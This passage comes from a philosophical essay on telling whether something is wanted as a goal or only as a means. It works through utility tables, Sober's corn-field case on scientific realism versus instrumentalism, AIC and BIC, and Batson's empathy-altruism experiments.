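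Her concern for equality depends on whether she values happiness, and not just on how much happiness there is. A table of her present utilities can't show this. We would also need to know how her utilities would change if she stopped caring about happiness. Treating evenly shared happiness as her single goal describes her present choices equally well, but it doesn't explain why her concern for equal shares would disappear along with her concern for happiness.

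### When one of the outcomes is impossible

Lena wants to swim the English Channel. Let G be swimming the whole way across and M be swimming at all. She can't have G without M.

| | Swims | Does not swim |
|---|---|---|
| Swims the Channel | 10 | Impossible |
| Does not swim the Channel | 0 | 0 |

Only the bottom row allows a comparison, and she is indifferent there. Swimming may be only a means to her goal, or she may love swimming when it gets her across and not otherwise. We could write 10 in the empty cell for the first possibility and 4 for the second, but we couldn't learn from any choice which number is right.

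We can fill the cell by choosing a broader goal. If G is reaching France, she can achieve it without swimming by taking the ferry. If she is just as happy with the ferry, swimming was a means of reaching France. If she turns the ferry down, she cares about something besides reaching France, which might be the swimming, the achievement or the record. But the broader goal may not be what she wanted in the first place.

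The test goes wrong in a different way when M is one of several parts of G. Mill thought of music and health as parts of happiness, which people want for their own sake and not merely as means to happiness. Suppose a music lover gets 6 units of happiness from music and 4 from food. To remove the music while keeping her happiness at 10, we must give her 6 more units from something else, such as better food. If she cares equally about each unit of happiness, she is indifferent to the change, and music seems to be a pure means. But we have compared music with a replacement of equal value, when we meant to compare it with having no music.

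We could instead list the ingredients and leave out happiness as a whole. Music then passes the test. But by choosing this list, we have already settled much of the dispute between Mill and his critics about whether people ultimately want anything except happiness. In "Hedonism", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore argued that if people want money and virtue for their own sake, this plainly contradicts Mill's claim that they desire only pleasure. We can't use the four-cell table to decide between Mill and Moore until we know whether "happiness" means a feeling that music causes or a whole that includes the music. If it is a feeling, we can at least imagine having it without the music.

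### Imagined comparisons

When an outcome is possible but never happens, we can ask people to imagine it instead. Ruth may never meet a pill that keeps her exactly as healthy as exercise does, but she can easily say whether she would take it. It is harder for her to imagine outcomes that would need a different human body, such as staying healthy without ever moving. She cannot imagine swimming the Channel without swimming, because that is a contradiction.

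Even in the easy cases, people may not accept what we ask them to suppose. Ruth wants exercise only for her health, so her true utility is 100 if she is healthy and 0 if she is ill, whether or not she exercises. When we ask her to imagine being healthy without exercise, she can't fully believe it, so she treats it as a 0.95 chance of health. When we ask her to imagine exercising and still being ill, she assumes a 0.05 chance that the exercise will work.

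| | With exercise | Without exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 100 | 95 |
| Not healthy | 5 | 0 |

The gap of 5 is just Ruth's doubt of 0.05 multiplied by the value of health, but it makes her look as if she slightly enjoys exercise for itself. We can check for this by asking her how likely she thought health was in each case, or by repeating the question with a less important benefit. If exercise only prevented colds, and avoiding a cold were worth 10 to her, the same doubt would produce a gap of only 0.5, whereas a real taste for exercise wouldn't shrink. A better test is to offer her real options that she believes give equal chances of health, as in the matched choices between pills and exercise, but this requires options she will trust.

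According to Fehige, a good imagined comparison requires the person to represent the prospect fully and vividly, when she is calm, sober and undistracted. She should also compare it with its opposite. In one of his examples, Mary has lived in a cosy flat for years, and the thought of living there no longer excites her, just because she is used to it. Similarly, after running every day for twenty years, Tom may feel very little when he imagines tomorrow's run, but a good deal more when he imagines never running again.

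### The miser

Mill thought money was originally no more desirable than a heap of "glittering pebbles". People first want it for what it can buy, but some come to want it for itself. Mill observed that the desire to have money often keeps growing while the desires for things it could buy are fading. For an old man, let G be having all the comforts money could buy, and let M be having savings he will never spend.

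| | With savings | Without savings |
|---|---|---|
| When young, with comforts | 10 | 10 |
| When young, without comforts | 0 | 0 |
| When old, with comforts | 10 | 8 |
| When old, without comforts | 2 | 0 |

The table for his old age shows that he now values savings for themselves. This is correct, even though he once wanted money only as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism makes a similar point about a soldier who wants to save others. He may have acquired this desire only because saving others used to benefit him, but it is still a desire to save them.

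We can be less sure of the verdict if we filled in the table from the old man's choices. Here are four old men who all keep saving, whether or not they have every comfort they want.

| | Why he goes on saving | Does he want savings for themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| Victor | He loves having money | Yes |
| Walter | He fears an emergency | No, he wants security |
| Hugo | He still assumes that more money will bring more comfort | No, he wants comfort |
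| Ivan | He has always saved and never stopped to ask why | No, he no longer wants them |

Like Priya, Walter has an unlisted goal, and listing it (security) solves the problem. Hugo has no unlisted goal, but he decided long ago that money brings comfort, and he still applies this rule when he already has every comfort money could buy. So he ranks two outcomes differently even though they are the same on all his goals, which violates the other assumption of the proof.

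Mill and Fehige both discuss cases like Ivan's in general terms. Mill distinguished will from desire and thought people can keep willing something from habit after they have stopped wanting it. Fehige recommends thinking vividly about our ends from time to time, so that we don't find out we have been working for something that stopped appealing to us ten years ago.

We can tell the four men apart by breaking the link between money and comfort. Suppose the government announces that the old banknotes will soon be worthless. Walter will want to exchange his at once. Hugo should lose interest in the old notes when he realises that they can't buy anything, and we could also point out to him that he has all the comforts he wants. Ivan might carry on for a while and then drift out of the habit. Victor will keep his notes if he loves the notes themselves, but he will exchange them if he loves being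 rich, so we have to be careful about what counts as "money".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a similar test for the theory that people ultimately want only their own welfare. Defenders of the theory would need to show that other desires soon fade once they lose their connection to the person's welfare, and the entry finds no such evidence. Tests of this kind are hard to apply because we don't know how long to wait. A habit may last for years, and a real goal may fade for unrelated reasons.

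### Whether beliefs or utilities define a means

Under Sober and Wilson's belief-based definition, whether something is a pure means depends on why a person wants it, whereas under the utility-based definition it depends only on whether the thing makes a difference to her once all her goals are fixed. The two definitions give the same answer for an agent who reasons perfectly, such as Ruth, but different answers for Hugo. He wants more savings only because he thinks they will bring him comfort, but he makes exactly the same choices as someone who loves money.

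The best argument for the belief-based definition is that it explains what would change Hugo's mind. He will stop saving if we show him that more money can't make him more comfortable, while the same information will have no effect on Victor. Calling savings a goal for both of them would hide this difference, which is a large part of why people care about the distinction between goals and means.

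Fehige provides another reason not to identify desires with choices. Suppose you have just bought an early Rembrandt and a friend asks if that was wise. "Yes, I had a tendency to" would be a strange answer, but it would make sense to say that you had set your heart on the painting. A table filled in purely from choices describes tendencies, and in Ivan's case there may be nothing behind the tendency that gives him a reason to save.

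Fehige's account doesn't tell us how to separate goals from means, though. His definition of desire excludes cases where someone is thrilled by a piece of news only because it will help her get other things she wants, so the account assumes that we can already recognise when something pleases her for its own sake. We could combine it with the weak dominance test by asking Ivan to imagine having all his comforts, first with the savings and then without them, and to say which thought pleases him more. This might miss some goals, since, as Mill pointed out, a person of settled virtue can pursue her purposes without thinking about the pleasure they bring.

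One argument for the utility-based definition is that "only because" is hard to apply. It might refer to the origin of a desire or to what sustains it now, and these are different for the miser. People are also often wrong about their reasons. The four utilities at least let us work out what someone would choose if the goal were available in another way, and we can check that without deciding which thoughts caused the person's behaviour. If a man kept saving whatever anyone told him and however often he thought it over, it would be odd to insist that he wanted money only as a means.

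I think the belief-based definition better explains what it is to want something as a means, and that the table is evidence about whether someone wants it that way. The evidence is good when she has thought about the comparison and understands that the goal is fixed. It is much weaker when she is following a rule or a habit. We then need to correct her beliefs, or give her time to reconsider, before we repeat the test, but we may change what she wants in the process.

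### Vague desires and exact numbers

Both definitions may also assume that people's desires are more definite than they are. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, criticises economists who replace people's inconsistent preferences with consistent ones and then treat these as the people's true interests. She grants that a rational person should have preferences that fit expected utility theory, but it doesn't follow that a person with vague desires already has one particular set of such preferences. There may be several ways to make that person's preferences precise, with nothing in their present desires to favour one.

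Thoma gives the example of someone who wants a tasteful flat. Replacing a single ornate golden door handle never seems to turn a tasteless flat into a tasteful one. So the person may be indifferent between each flat and the next in a long series of tiny improvements but still prefer the last flat to the first, which violates transitivity.

The same thing can happen with exercise. Suppose Nina's health is fixed, and she compares morning walks of different lengths.

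| Comparison | Nina's answer | Apparent status of walking |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes or 31 minutes | Indifferent | Pure means |
| No walk or 60 minutes | Prefers 60 minutes | Valued for itself |

If she is indifferent to every extra minute, no utility function can represent her answers, because sixty equalities in a row would make the longest walk exactly as good as no walk. Expected utility theory requires her to prefer at least one length to the length a minute shorter, but her love of walking need not determine which. Testing large differences avoids the false verdict, but it shows only that she values walking, not whether a particular extra minute matters to her.

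People can also be unsure how to weigh options that are each clearly defined. Suppose someone can't decide between a life with daily exercise and an equally healthy life with more free time. If she were exactly indifferent, adding £10 to one option would make her prefer it. If she is still undecided with the £10 added, we shouldn't write a = b and conclude that exercise is a pure means. One remedy is to keep every table that fits her attitudes and accept only the verdicts on which they all agree. If a − b could be anything from −1 to 2, we have no verdict. If it could be anything from 1 to 5, and exercise does no harm in the other row, she values exercise for itself, although we can't say how much. Thoma suggests that economists could likewise either measure welfare in a way that leaves some rankings undetermined or adopt a less subjective notion of welfare. She regards the choice as partly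 moral and political.

An analyst who insists on a single table has to fill in whatever a person's desires leave unsettled, and may use her own values to do it. Thoma notes that writers on nudging tend to presume that consumers really prefer the healthier of two options. A doctor who made the same kind of assumption might treat exercise as only a means to health when a patient's desires don't settle whether it is also a goal.

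Attitudes to risk can be unsettled too. Thoma discusses Maurice Allais's pair of choices, in which the prizes are sums of money. We can replace the money with health and exercise. Someone prefers health without exercise for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of health without exercise, a 10 per cent chance of both and a 1 per cent chance of neither. But she also prefers a 10 per cent chance of both to an 11 per cent chance of health without exercise, where she otherwise gets neither health nor exercise.

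Let having both health and exercise be worth 100, having neither 0, and having health alone b. The first preference requires b > 0.89b + 10, so b must be greater than about 90.9. The second requires 10 > 0.11b, so b must be less than about 90.9. She can make her preferences consistent by changing either one, and Thoma thinks that often nothing in a person's attitudes determines which she should change. If she prefers having both to having health alone, b is below 100 whichever she changes, and exercise still passes the top row of the test. But whether exercise adds more or less than about 9.1 to good health isn't settled until she decides which preference to change.

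## A worked case: do scientists want true theories or accurate predictions?

Scientists look for theories that are true and simple, predict well, and explain many facts at once. Philosophers disagree about which of these properties matter in their own right. In *Instrumentalism Revisited*, Sober defines scientific realism as the view that the goal of science is to find true theories, and instrumentalism as the rival view that its only ultimate goal is predictive accuracy. On this version of instrumentalism, simplicity, unification and even a good fit with existing data are means to accurate prediction. So if two theories predict equally well, an instrumentalist doesn't care which is simpler.

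Instrumentalists used to add that theories are neither true nor false, because they are just tools. Sober attributes this claim to a bad theory of meaning and drops it. In his version, an instrumentalist can agree that a theory is false and still prefer it.

Scientists also want other things, such as to impress their colleagues. Sober sets these aside and asks what goal would make sense of the standards scientists use to tell good inferences from bad ones. He compares this to a biologist working out what a trait is for. Asking scientists may not reveal the goal, because people can follow a rule without knowing what it achieves.

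### Nagel's claim that the difference is verbal

Ernest Nagel called the difference between realism and instrumentalism merely "verbal", because both recommend the same choices in any concrete case. If true theories also predict best, someone who wants truth and someone who wants accuracy will pick the same theories, just as Ruth and Tom both exercise. Psillos (2022), in *Re-inflating the Realism-Instrumentalism Controversy*, objects that this view underestimates how much the two sides disagree about what exists. They may well disagree about whether there are electrons, but that doesn't mean they would ever choose different theories.

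Sober looks for a choice that would distinguish wanting true theories from wanting accurate predictions. His tables can be combined into one four-cell table, with accuracy as G and truth as M. The labels H1 to H4 are his, and the cells describe what scientists believe about each theory.

| | Believed true (M) | Believed false |
|---|---|---|
| Believed more accurate (G) | H1 | H4 |
| Believed less accurate | H3 | H2 |

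He discusses four choices between these theories.

| Choice | Wants only truth | Wants only accuracy | Wants both |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 or H2 | H1 | H1 | H1 |
| H3 or H4 | H3 | H4 | Depends on the weights |
| H4 or H2 | Indifferent | H4 | H4 |
| H1 or H4 | H1 | Indifferent | H1 |

Nagel's claim is correct for H1 and H2. H3 and H4 are a conflict case, where the realist and the instrumentalist disagree about which to choose. But scientists who choose H4 over H3 may still want truth and just give accuracy more weight. The choice between H1 and H4 is a better test of whether truth matters to them at all, because the two are equally accurate.

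### Why aiming at the truth may not be the best way to predict

One could argue that conflict cases can't arise. Everything you deduce from a true theory is true, whereas a false theory may lead you to false predictions, so the true theory is a "sure thing" if you want true predictions.

Sober points out that many predictions are not deductions and that accuracy comes in degrees. Still, the idea behind the argument holds in some simple cases without those assumptions. Suppose someone estimates the average height of the corn in a field and uses the estimate to predict the average height in new samples. If the true average is μ, the estimate is θ, each new sample has n plants and the variance of their heights is σ², the expected squared error is

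(θ − μ)² + σ²/n

The second term comes from randomness in the draw, so no estimate can remove it. The first is zero only if θ = μ, so no estimate predicts better than the true average.

Even if a true theory would give the most accurate predictions, it doesn't follow that anyone who wants accurate predictions should try to find the truth. That inference needs the principle that if you want as much of A as possible, and T would give you the most A, then you should aim at T. Sober shows that this principle is false by imagining a trip to Fred's house. One of the buses numbered 1 to 10 stops at Fred's door, but you don't know which, and the other nine go far away. The buses numbered 11 to 20 all stop near his house, but not at the door. Say that "far away" is 10 kilometres and "near" is half a kilometre.

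| | Chance of reaching the door | Average distance from the door |
|---|---|---|
| Low-numbered bus | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 km |
| High-numbered bus | 0 | 0.5 km |

If you care only about reaching the door, you should take a low-numbered bus, but if you want to get as close as you can, you should take a high-numbered one, even though the bus that reaches the door has a low number. On these figures, low-numbered buses would be better on average only if the other nine low-numbered buses stopped within about 0.56 kilometres of the house. Someone who watched you board bus 14 could infer that reaching the door wasn't your only goal.

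### Two fields of corn

Sober's conflict case is a routine problem in statistics. A researcher wants to compare the heights of corn plants in two large fields. She measures 10 plants from each and finds averages of 60 and 62 inches. She considers two hypotheses:

- **Null:** the two fields have exactly the same average height.
- **Diff:** their average heights differ.

By convention, she rejects Null and accepts Diff only if the gap between her samples is statistically significant, meaning that a gap at least that large would occur no more than 5 per cent of the time if Null were true. Suppose the standard deviation of heights within each field is 4 inches. (Sober's example has a variance of one inch, which would make a 2-inch gap clearly significant.) Under Null, a gap of 2 inches or more would occur about a quarter of the time, so she neither rejects Null nor accepts Diff.

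Yet she knows that Null is false, because two large fields of corn won't have the same average height to a thousand decimal places. A statistics blog post, *ok i reread that classic paper by paul meehl and* (2026), treats it as common knowledge that researchers can reject a null hypothesis if they gather enough data. If she only wanted to know which hypothesis was true, she could accept Diff without measuring any plants.

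Her practice makes more sense if she wants to predict the heights of new samples. She first fits each hypothesis to her data. The best-fitting version of Null has an average of 61 inches in both fields, and the best-fitting version of Diff has averages of 60 and 62. Diff fits the old data better, but part of the gap between the two averages may be due to chance. If she treats chance variation as a real difference, she over-fits the data, and her predictions become less accurate.

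Suppose the two fields' true average heights differ by 1 inch. Under Diff, she estimates each field's average from its own n plants, with an expected squared error of 16/n. Under Null, she pools all 2n plants, which halves this error to 8/n. But each field's true average is half an inch from the average of the two, so pooling also adds 0.25 to the expected squared error, however many plants she measures.

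| Plants from each field | Expected squared error with Null | Expected squared error with Diff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| 32 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

With 10 plants from each field, Null predicts better even though it is false. By this measure, it does so whenever the true difference is less than 1.41σ/√n, or about 1.8 inches here. Sober reports a similar threshold, about 1.35σ/√n, which Branden Fitelson worked out. If Null were true, however, Diff could not be expected to predict better.

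Diff is like the low-numbered buses. One version of it gives the exact true heights and would predict better than anything else, but she doesn't know which version that is. No version of Null gives the true heights, but Null may be expected to get her closer to them.

### Estimating accuracy from the data

The researcher doesn't know the true difference, so she can't use this table to choose. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proved in 1973 that she can estimate predictive accuracy from her data. His theorem applies to families of hypotheses, whose members differ only in the values of some adjustable numbers, or parameters. The estimated accuracy of a family is

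log-likelihood of its best-fitting member − k

A hypothesis's likelihood is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Subtracting k corrects for over-fitting, since each extra parameter makes it easier to fit chance features of the data. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, is the rule of choosing the family with the highest score.

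Diff has one more parameter than Null, so its log-likelihood must be more than 1 higher for it to score better. If the sample averages differ by D, the gain in log-likelihood is nD²/(4σ²). With 10 plants from each field and a gap of 2 inches, the gain is 10 × 4/64 = 0.625, so Null scores higher. With 1,000 plants from each field and the same gap, the gain is 62.5, and Diff scores much higher.

This matches standard practice in both of these cases, but not in every case. With 10 plants from each field, AIC favors Diff once the gap exceeds about 2.5 inches, while the usual test rejects Null only above about 3.5. Lin (2024) notes in *Scientific Realism vs. Anti-Realism* that using AIC in a problem like this amounts to using a confidence level of 84.3 per cent instead of 95. If the gap is 3 inches, a researcher who follows the usual convention keeps Null even though its estimated accuracy is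 lower than Diff's. She may have a further goal, such as not announcing differences that later disappear. Sober says that his argument doesn't depend on Akaike's framework. It requires only that a false hypothesis can sometimes predict better than a true one, and that scientists choose accordingly.

### How a realist can explain the corn case

A realist might say that by Null scientists mean only that the heights are about the same. Sober asks how close the heights must be. If they must be within a tiny fraction of an inch, the researcher still knows that Null is false. If they must be within 2 inches, she shouldn't reject Null when two very large samples differ by 1 inch, but standard practice is to reject it. I think this defeats any version of the realist's reply that uses a fixed margin.

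Perhaps scientists want the truth but are bad at pursuing it. Sober borrows a test for this from his colleague Haskell Fain, who asked how we know that basketball players aren't trying to miss. We could tell the players how to miss more often and see whether they take the advice. Similarly, we could explain to scientists that Null is always false and see whether they start rejecting it regardless of the data. Sober suspects they wouldn't, but he doesn't report running this test.

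A better reply is that Diff is true but almost uninformative. Mohammadian (2025), in *Theoretical Virtues, Truth, and the Epistemic Aim of Scientific Theorizing*, borrows the example of geologists who carefully count and classify billions of grains of sand on a beach. They collect many truths, but we wouldn't call this great scientific progress. If realists want *informative* truths, the four-cell table leaves out information as a goal, much as Priya's first table left out company.

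The researcher may want to know, for instance, which field is taller. If she had no prior view, her samples leave about a 13 per cent chance that the field with the shorter sample is actually taller. So someone who wanted true and informative answers might also suspend judgment. That goal explains why she doesn't announce a difference, but not why she would predict 61 inches for both fields. The prediction is therefore better evidence for instrumentalism than her failure to reject Null.

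Even that prediction fits a realist who wants to be *close* to the truth. Sober agrees that fitted Null is probably closer to the true heights than fitted Diff, but replies that the researcher is still declining to reject a hypothesis she knows is false. This counts only against a realist who cares whether a hypothesis is exactly true. The errors in the table measure distance from the true heights, so anyone who wants to minimise that distance will make the same choices as someone who wants accurate predictions.

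The same is true more generally if closeness to the truth is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is how far a hypothesis's probabilities are from the true ones. In Akaike's framework, a hypothesis is more accurate the higher the expected log-likelihood of new data under it. The divergence equals a constant minus this expected log-likelihood, and the constant is the same for every hypothesis, so ranking hypotheses by accuracy also ranks them by closeness to the truth in this sense. Fatollahi argues in *Akaike and the No Miracle Argument for Scientific Realism* that realism about this kind of closeness plausibly explains why science predicts so well, but probably falls short of what realists hoped for.

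*Realism versus Instrumentalism in a New Statistical Framework* defends realism with computer simulations in which predictive success depends on closeness to the truth, even in the kind of case that Sober uses. However, scientists could value closeness to the truth as a means to predictive success, or predictive success as a sign of closeness to the truth, and the simulations can't show which of the two they want for its own sake.

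Sober considers defining closeness for Null and Diff as whole hypotheses, without fitting them first. Suppose each field's average lies between 0 and 100 inches, and we measure Diff's distance from the truth as the average distance of all the differences it allows. If the true difference is 1 inch, Null is 1 inch from the truth and Diff about 50. On this measure Diff is never closer than Null, whatever the true difference, so the measure can't explain why scientists look at data before choosing. Ilkka Niiniluoto's measure avoids this problem by giving separate weights to truth and to information. But those weights depend on what the inquirer values, so we would need to know her goals to say which hypothesis is closer. Sober allows that if a measure of closeness always ranked hypotheses as predictive accuracy does, Nagel might be right that the difference is verbal.

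### When two theories predict equally well

Sober says that if scientific practice provides methods for choosing between theories that predict equally well, this favours realism. Many philosophers think that simplicity and unification provide such methods, but he disagrees.

The shift from Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy to Copernicus's sun-centred system is a possible example. According to *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, a chapter of *The Material Theory of Induction*, the Copernican system predicted the positions of the planets somewhat better because it used more recent observations, but Ptolemy's followers could have matched it with some adjustments to their own. The Copernican system won because it was simpler and more harmonious. It used the earth's motion to explain patterns that Ptolemy's followers had to treat as coincidences.

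An astronomer could have preferred Copernicus for several reasons, so her preference alone would not decide between H1 and H4. She might have thought his system was true, loved its simplicity, or expected it to do better with new kinds of observation. Copernicus's publisher, Osiander, suggested another reason in a preface he added, where he wrote that the hypotheses need not be true and that astronomers would choose whichever was easiest to grasp. To isolate the desire for truth, we would need two theories that were equally simple and convenient, and that astronomers expected to predict equally well in future. It is hard to see what reason they would then have to think one was true and the other false.

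### Simplicity as a goal or a means

We can apply the same test to simplicity, but we have to be careful about what we hold fixed. Suppose a scientist is choosing between a straight line, which has two adjustable parameters, and a parabola, which has three.

| | Log-likelihood | Parameters | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fit: line | −50 | 2 | −52 |
| Same fit: parabola | −50 | 3 | −53 |
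| Same estimated accuracy: line | −50 | 2 | −52 |
| Same estimated accuracy: parabola | −49 | 3 | −52 |

If the curves fit the data equally well, an instrumentalist prefers the line because she expects it to predict better. That doesn't show that she values simplicity for its own sake, because fit is another means to accuracy, and we haven't held accuracy itself fixed. If the estimated accuracies are equal, she should be indifferent. Someone who still prefers the line wants something other than accuracy, possibly simplicity.

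Sober (2002) writes in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?* that if nobody can justify simplicity by some further goal, we should either stop using it to judge hypotheses or treat it as valuable for its own sake. He thinks the justification may differ from problem to problem, and that avoiding over-fitting is only one such justification.

*Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* argues more firmly that truth is the end and simplicity a means. Simplicity works as a means only because it stands in for background facts about the subject being studied. The chapter objects to calling simplicity a "virtue" or "value" because this suggests that scientists value it for its own sake and may choose it freely. If they want it as a guide to the truth, whether it is a good guide depends on the world.

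### Breaking ties and setting a price

Even if simplicity is only a means, scientists need to know how much it should count. Sober distinguishes between showing that simplicity breaks ties and showing how to weigh it against other advantages. A tie-breaker isn't enough, because two curves almost never fit the data equally well and scientists have to decide how much fit to give up for a simpler one.

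AIC penalises each extra parameter by 1 unit of log-likelihood. A rival criterion, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), penalises it by log(n)/2, where n is the number of observations, which is about 1.5 for the researcher's 20 plants. So an extra parameter must make the data about 2.7 times as probable to be worth including under AIC, and about 4.5 times as probable under BIC. With 2,000 plants, the figure is still 2.7 under AIC but rises to about 45 under BIC. Both criteria favour the simpler family when two families fit equally well, so they differ only in how they trade fit against simplicity.

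The philosopher Thomas Kuhn thought that the weights scientists give to different virtues were a matter of taste. Sober replies that Kuhn offers little argument for this, and that we have to examine particular proposals such as AIC and BIC. Whether the weights are a matter of taste depends partly on whether simplicity is a goal. If a scientist wants simplicity only as a means to accuracy, there is a fact about how much fit she should give up for it, and she can get that amount wrong. If she wants simplicity for itself, the right amount also depends on her preferences, like the 25 units that Nadia gives to exercise.

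Lin explains why we can't always infer a scientist's goal from her choice of criterion. Statisticians have proved which criterion works better with large samples, and the answer depends on what the scientist believes as well as on what she wants to know.

| What she wants to know | What she assumes | Better criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Which model predicts best | None of the models is true | AIC |
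| Which model predicts best | One of the models is true | BIC |
| Which model is true | One of the models is true | BIC |

If she uses BIC, she may want either true theories or accurate predictions. We need to know her assumptions to tell which, just as we needed to know what Omar believed about the pill.

How simple a model is also depends on what we count. One of Sober's examples is psychological egoism, the theory that people ultimately want only their own benefit. It seems simpler than the view that people also ultimately want to help others, because it includes fewer kinds of ultimate desire. But to explain why anyone helps, it needs the extra belief that helping will benefit the helper. So a model with fewer goals may need more beliefs about means, and we can't choose it for its simplicity until we decide whether goals or beliefs count more toward complexity.

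### More than one goal

The corn case suggests that truth isn't scientists' only goal, but Sober doesn't conclude that they want only accurate predictions, because the case is consistent with their wanting both. He also finds some evidence for pluralism in the case. The researcher uses scientific reasoning to judge both that Diff is true and that Null will predict better, and she doesn't need a further verdict on which hypothesis to "really" accept.

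Sober (2023), in *Realism, Empiricism, Instrumentalism*, leans further towards pluralism. He holds that truth and accuracy are both legitimate goals, and that a scientist may be a realist about one problem and an instrumentalist about another. Instrumentalism is especially relevant to models with idealisations, where scientists prefer some options to others even though all are false, as in the choice between H4 and H2. Lin adds that even an instrumentalist wants some truths, such as the truth about which model predicts best.

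Mohammadian defends a broader view: the aim of scientific theorising is to find theories with the best balance of virtues, including accuracy, simplicity, scope and explanatory power. Carl Hempel had proposed that these virtues are parts of the goal rather than means to it, and Kuhn accepted this as an improvement on his own account. Mohammadian argues that realists should accept it too. To build an electron microscope, for example, physicists needed a theory of electrons that was consistent, precise and broad in scope. Only a theory with such virtues lets them detect and manipulate electrons, and this ability justifies believing that the theory is true.

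I don't think this makes the virtues goals. If Ruth learned that she couldn't be healthy without exercise, she would have a stronger reason to exercise, but would still want to exercise only for her health. Mohammadian also cites a survey in which scientists treated the virtues as more than a practical convenience, but grants that scientists might still want the virtues as means to truth or to solving problems.

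Another of his arguments resembles Nagel's. Realists and their opponents rarely disagree about whether a particular choice of theory was rational, so he concludes that their dispute isn't about the aim of theorising. But the three models of Omar also predicted the same choices until someone offered him a pill. Agreement about past choices is good evidence of a shared goal only if the goals in question would have led to different choices in some of those cases.

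Hricko's *How to understand empirical adequacy as an aim of science* discusses a case that does separate two possible goals. Gideon Rosen devised it to show that fitting everything people ever observe can't be the primary aim of science. An archaeologist has a theory that fits every Etruscan urn anyone has found, and only one remaining site might contain more. If her sole aim is a theory that fits everything people ever observe, she should destroy the site so that no new urn can refute her theory. A real archaeologist would dig instead.

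The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposes a stronger aim, a theory that fits everything observable, whether or not anyone observes it. On that view, destroying the site doesn't help, because the theory must still fit the buried urns. Hricko instead keeps the weaker aim, adds others, such as making new observations for their own sake, and treats none of them as primary. The archaeologist's decision to dig fits both views. To choose between them, we would have to ask whether she would still want to dig up the urns if she already knew her theory was right about them.

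## Experiments that separate a goal from a means

To learn whether an archaeologist digs only to find the right theory, we would have to give her a theory that she knows is right and see whether she still wants to dig. We can't do that, but psychologists have made similar offers to people who were about to help a stranger. Economists and computer scientists have found other ways to separate a goal from its usual means.

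Batson and Shaw (1991) explain the method with a story in *Evidence for Altruism*. One morning Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive to her rich colleague Frank. He can't tell whether she likes him or just wants him to take her to a concert. After lunch she finds two concert tickets from her father in her mail, walks coolly past Frank and invites John. The tickets work like Omar's pill, because they let her go to the concert without Frank. Her behaviour in the morning fitted either motive, but her coolness once she had the tickets suggests that she was attentive to Frank because she wanted to go to the concert.

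### Offering relief without helping

The best-known of these experiments test egoism against altruism, the view that people sometimes have an ultimate desire for someone else's well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* points out that both could be false, because people may ultimately want to take revenge or do their duty.

The psychologist Daniel Batson has spent decades testing the idea that empathy produces an altruistic desire. By empathy he means feelings such as sympathy and tenderness towards someone in need. People who feel more empathy tend to help more, but an egoist can explain this too, by saying that they help to end their own discomfort at watching someone suffer.

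In *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), Batson and his colleagues gave people a way to end their own distress at someone's suffering without helping. In the first experiment, 44 female students each watched a woman called Elaine on what they believed was closed-circuit television. Elaine appeared to be receiving electric shocks during a task and to find them very uncomfortable. She was actually working for the experimenters, and the students were watching a recording. After two trials, the experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

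Some students could go home if they refused, while others would have to watch eight more trials. To vary empathy, the experimenters showed each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Her values and interests were either very like the student's own or very unlike them. This is how many students agreed to take the shocks:

| | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Free to leave | 2 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
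| Must watch eight more trials | 7 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

A student who only wants to end her own distress should leave if she can. Most of the low-empathy students did, but almost all the high-empathy students stayed and took the shocks.

With only 11 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a 20-point fall in helping among the high-empathy students. But helping fell by 45 points among the others, and Batson's team found the same pattern in further experiments with different people in need and different ways of making escape easy.

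There was one exception. When the experimenters said that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", even students who felt a lot of empathy helped less if they could leave. To see why this is compatible with altruism, suppose that ending her own distress is worth 10 to a student, and that ending Elaine's suffering is worth a further 6 if she cares about Elaine for Elaine's own sake. Taking mild shocks is worth −4 to her, and taking painful ones is worth −12.

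| | Takes the shocks | Leaves, if she can | Stays and watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only relief, mild shocks | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Also cares about Elaine, mild shocks | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| Wants only relief, painful shocks | −2 | 10 | 0 |
| Also cares about Elaine, painful shocks | 4 | 10 | 0 |

When the shocks are painful, a student who cares about Elaine helps only if the student can't leave. A student who wants only relief also helps only if she can't leave when the shocks are mild. So if a student helps when she could leave, that is evidence that she has some goal besides relief. But a student who leaves may still have that goal and give it too little weight to make her help.

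The inference also assumes that leaving would end the student's distress, but she might keep thinking about Elaine. Suppose she wants only relief and thinks she has an even chance of forgetting Elaine once she gets home. Leaving is then worth 5 to her and taking the mild shocks is worth 6, so she helps. To test this explanation, Stocks and colleagues varied how easy people thought it would be to forget the victim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, empathy was still associated with helping when people expected to forget easily.

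The early experiments were small, and many psychology findings from that period have failed to replicate. The link between empathy and helping seems sound, since McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed it in 2018 in a preregistered study of 680 online participants. But everyone in the debate accepts that link. They disagree about what people with empathy want, and we need the escape experiments to address that.

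### Other rewards for helping

Relief from distress is only one reward a helper might want for herself. Batson and his colleagues tested several others in the same way, by letting people have the suspected reward without helping. Batson and Shaw review these experiments.

| Suspected goal | How people could get it without helping | What people with high empathy did |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding other people's disapproval | Nobody would know if they refused | Still helped more than people with low empathy |
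| Avoiding guilt | They had a good excuse for refusing | Helped as readily as without the excuse |
| Feeling proud of having helped | No other way, so the experimenters measured mood when chance ended the need | Felt just as good as when they helped |
| Cheering themselves up | They expected something pleasant whether or not they helped | Still helped more than people with low empathy |

In the experiment on disapproval, participants read notes from a lonely student called Janet and could then volunteer to spend time with her. In the secret version, the notes and replies travelled in sealed envelopes, and Janet would never learn that anyone had refused.

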